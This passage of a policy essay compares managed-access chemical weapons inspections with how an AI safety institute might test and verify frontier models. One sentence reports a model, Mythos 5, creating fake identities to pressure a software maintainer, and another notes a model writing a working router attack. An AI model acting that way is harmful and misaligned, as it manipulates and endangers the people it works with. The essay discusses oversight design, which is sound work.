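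In return, a country that blocks full access to something must make every reasonable effort to show that what it withholds is unrelated to the suspicion. AI developers could accept the same duty. If a developer won't let AISI examine a model's internals, it could run AISI's program itself while AISI's staff watch. If it won't hand over all its own test transcripts, it could let AISI choose twenty at random.

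Inspections also go more smoothly when everyone knows the rules beforehand. Australia's law implementing the treaty has a separate section on managed access (Australian Government, 1994). UK government guidance (2016) covers the process for British plants from the first notification to the follow-up. AI developers and testers still have to negotiate most of these rules for each agreement.

The comparison with chemical inspections is weaker for the most dangerous tests. Inspectors look for chemicals on a list, so an instrument can report only "present" or "absent". AISI can do something similar when it checks whether a model refuses a fixed set of requests. But it often doesn't know in advance what it is looking for. Nobody had listed "creates fake identities to pressure a software maintainer" as a behaviour to test for before Mythos 5 did it. A chemical plant can also cover secret equipment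 without hiding evidence of a weapon, but when a model writes a working attack on a common router, the attack code is both the evidence and the secret.

Managed access is also unproven where suspicion is strongest, because no country had requested a challenge inspection by 2021. Most experience comes from routine inspections, in which both sides expect the plant to pass. AI developers and testers could start in the same way. They could run repeatable tests of refusals in an enclave and keep hacking tests on the developer's servers, where the developer can see what the testers take away.
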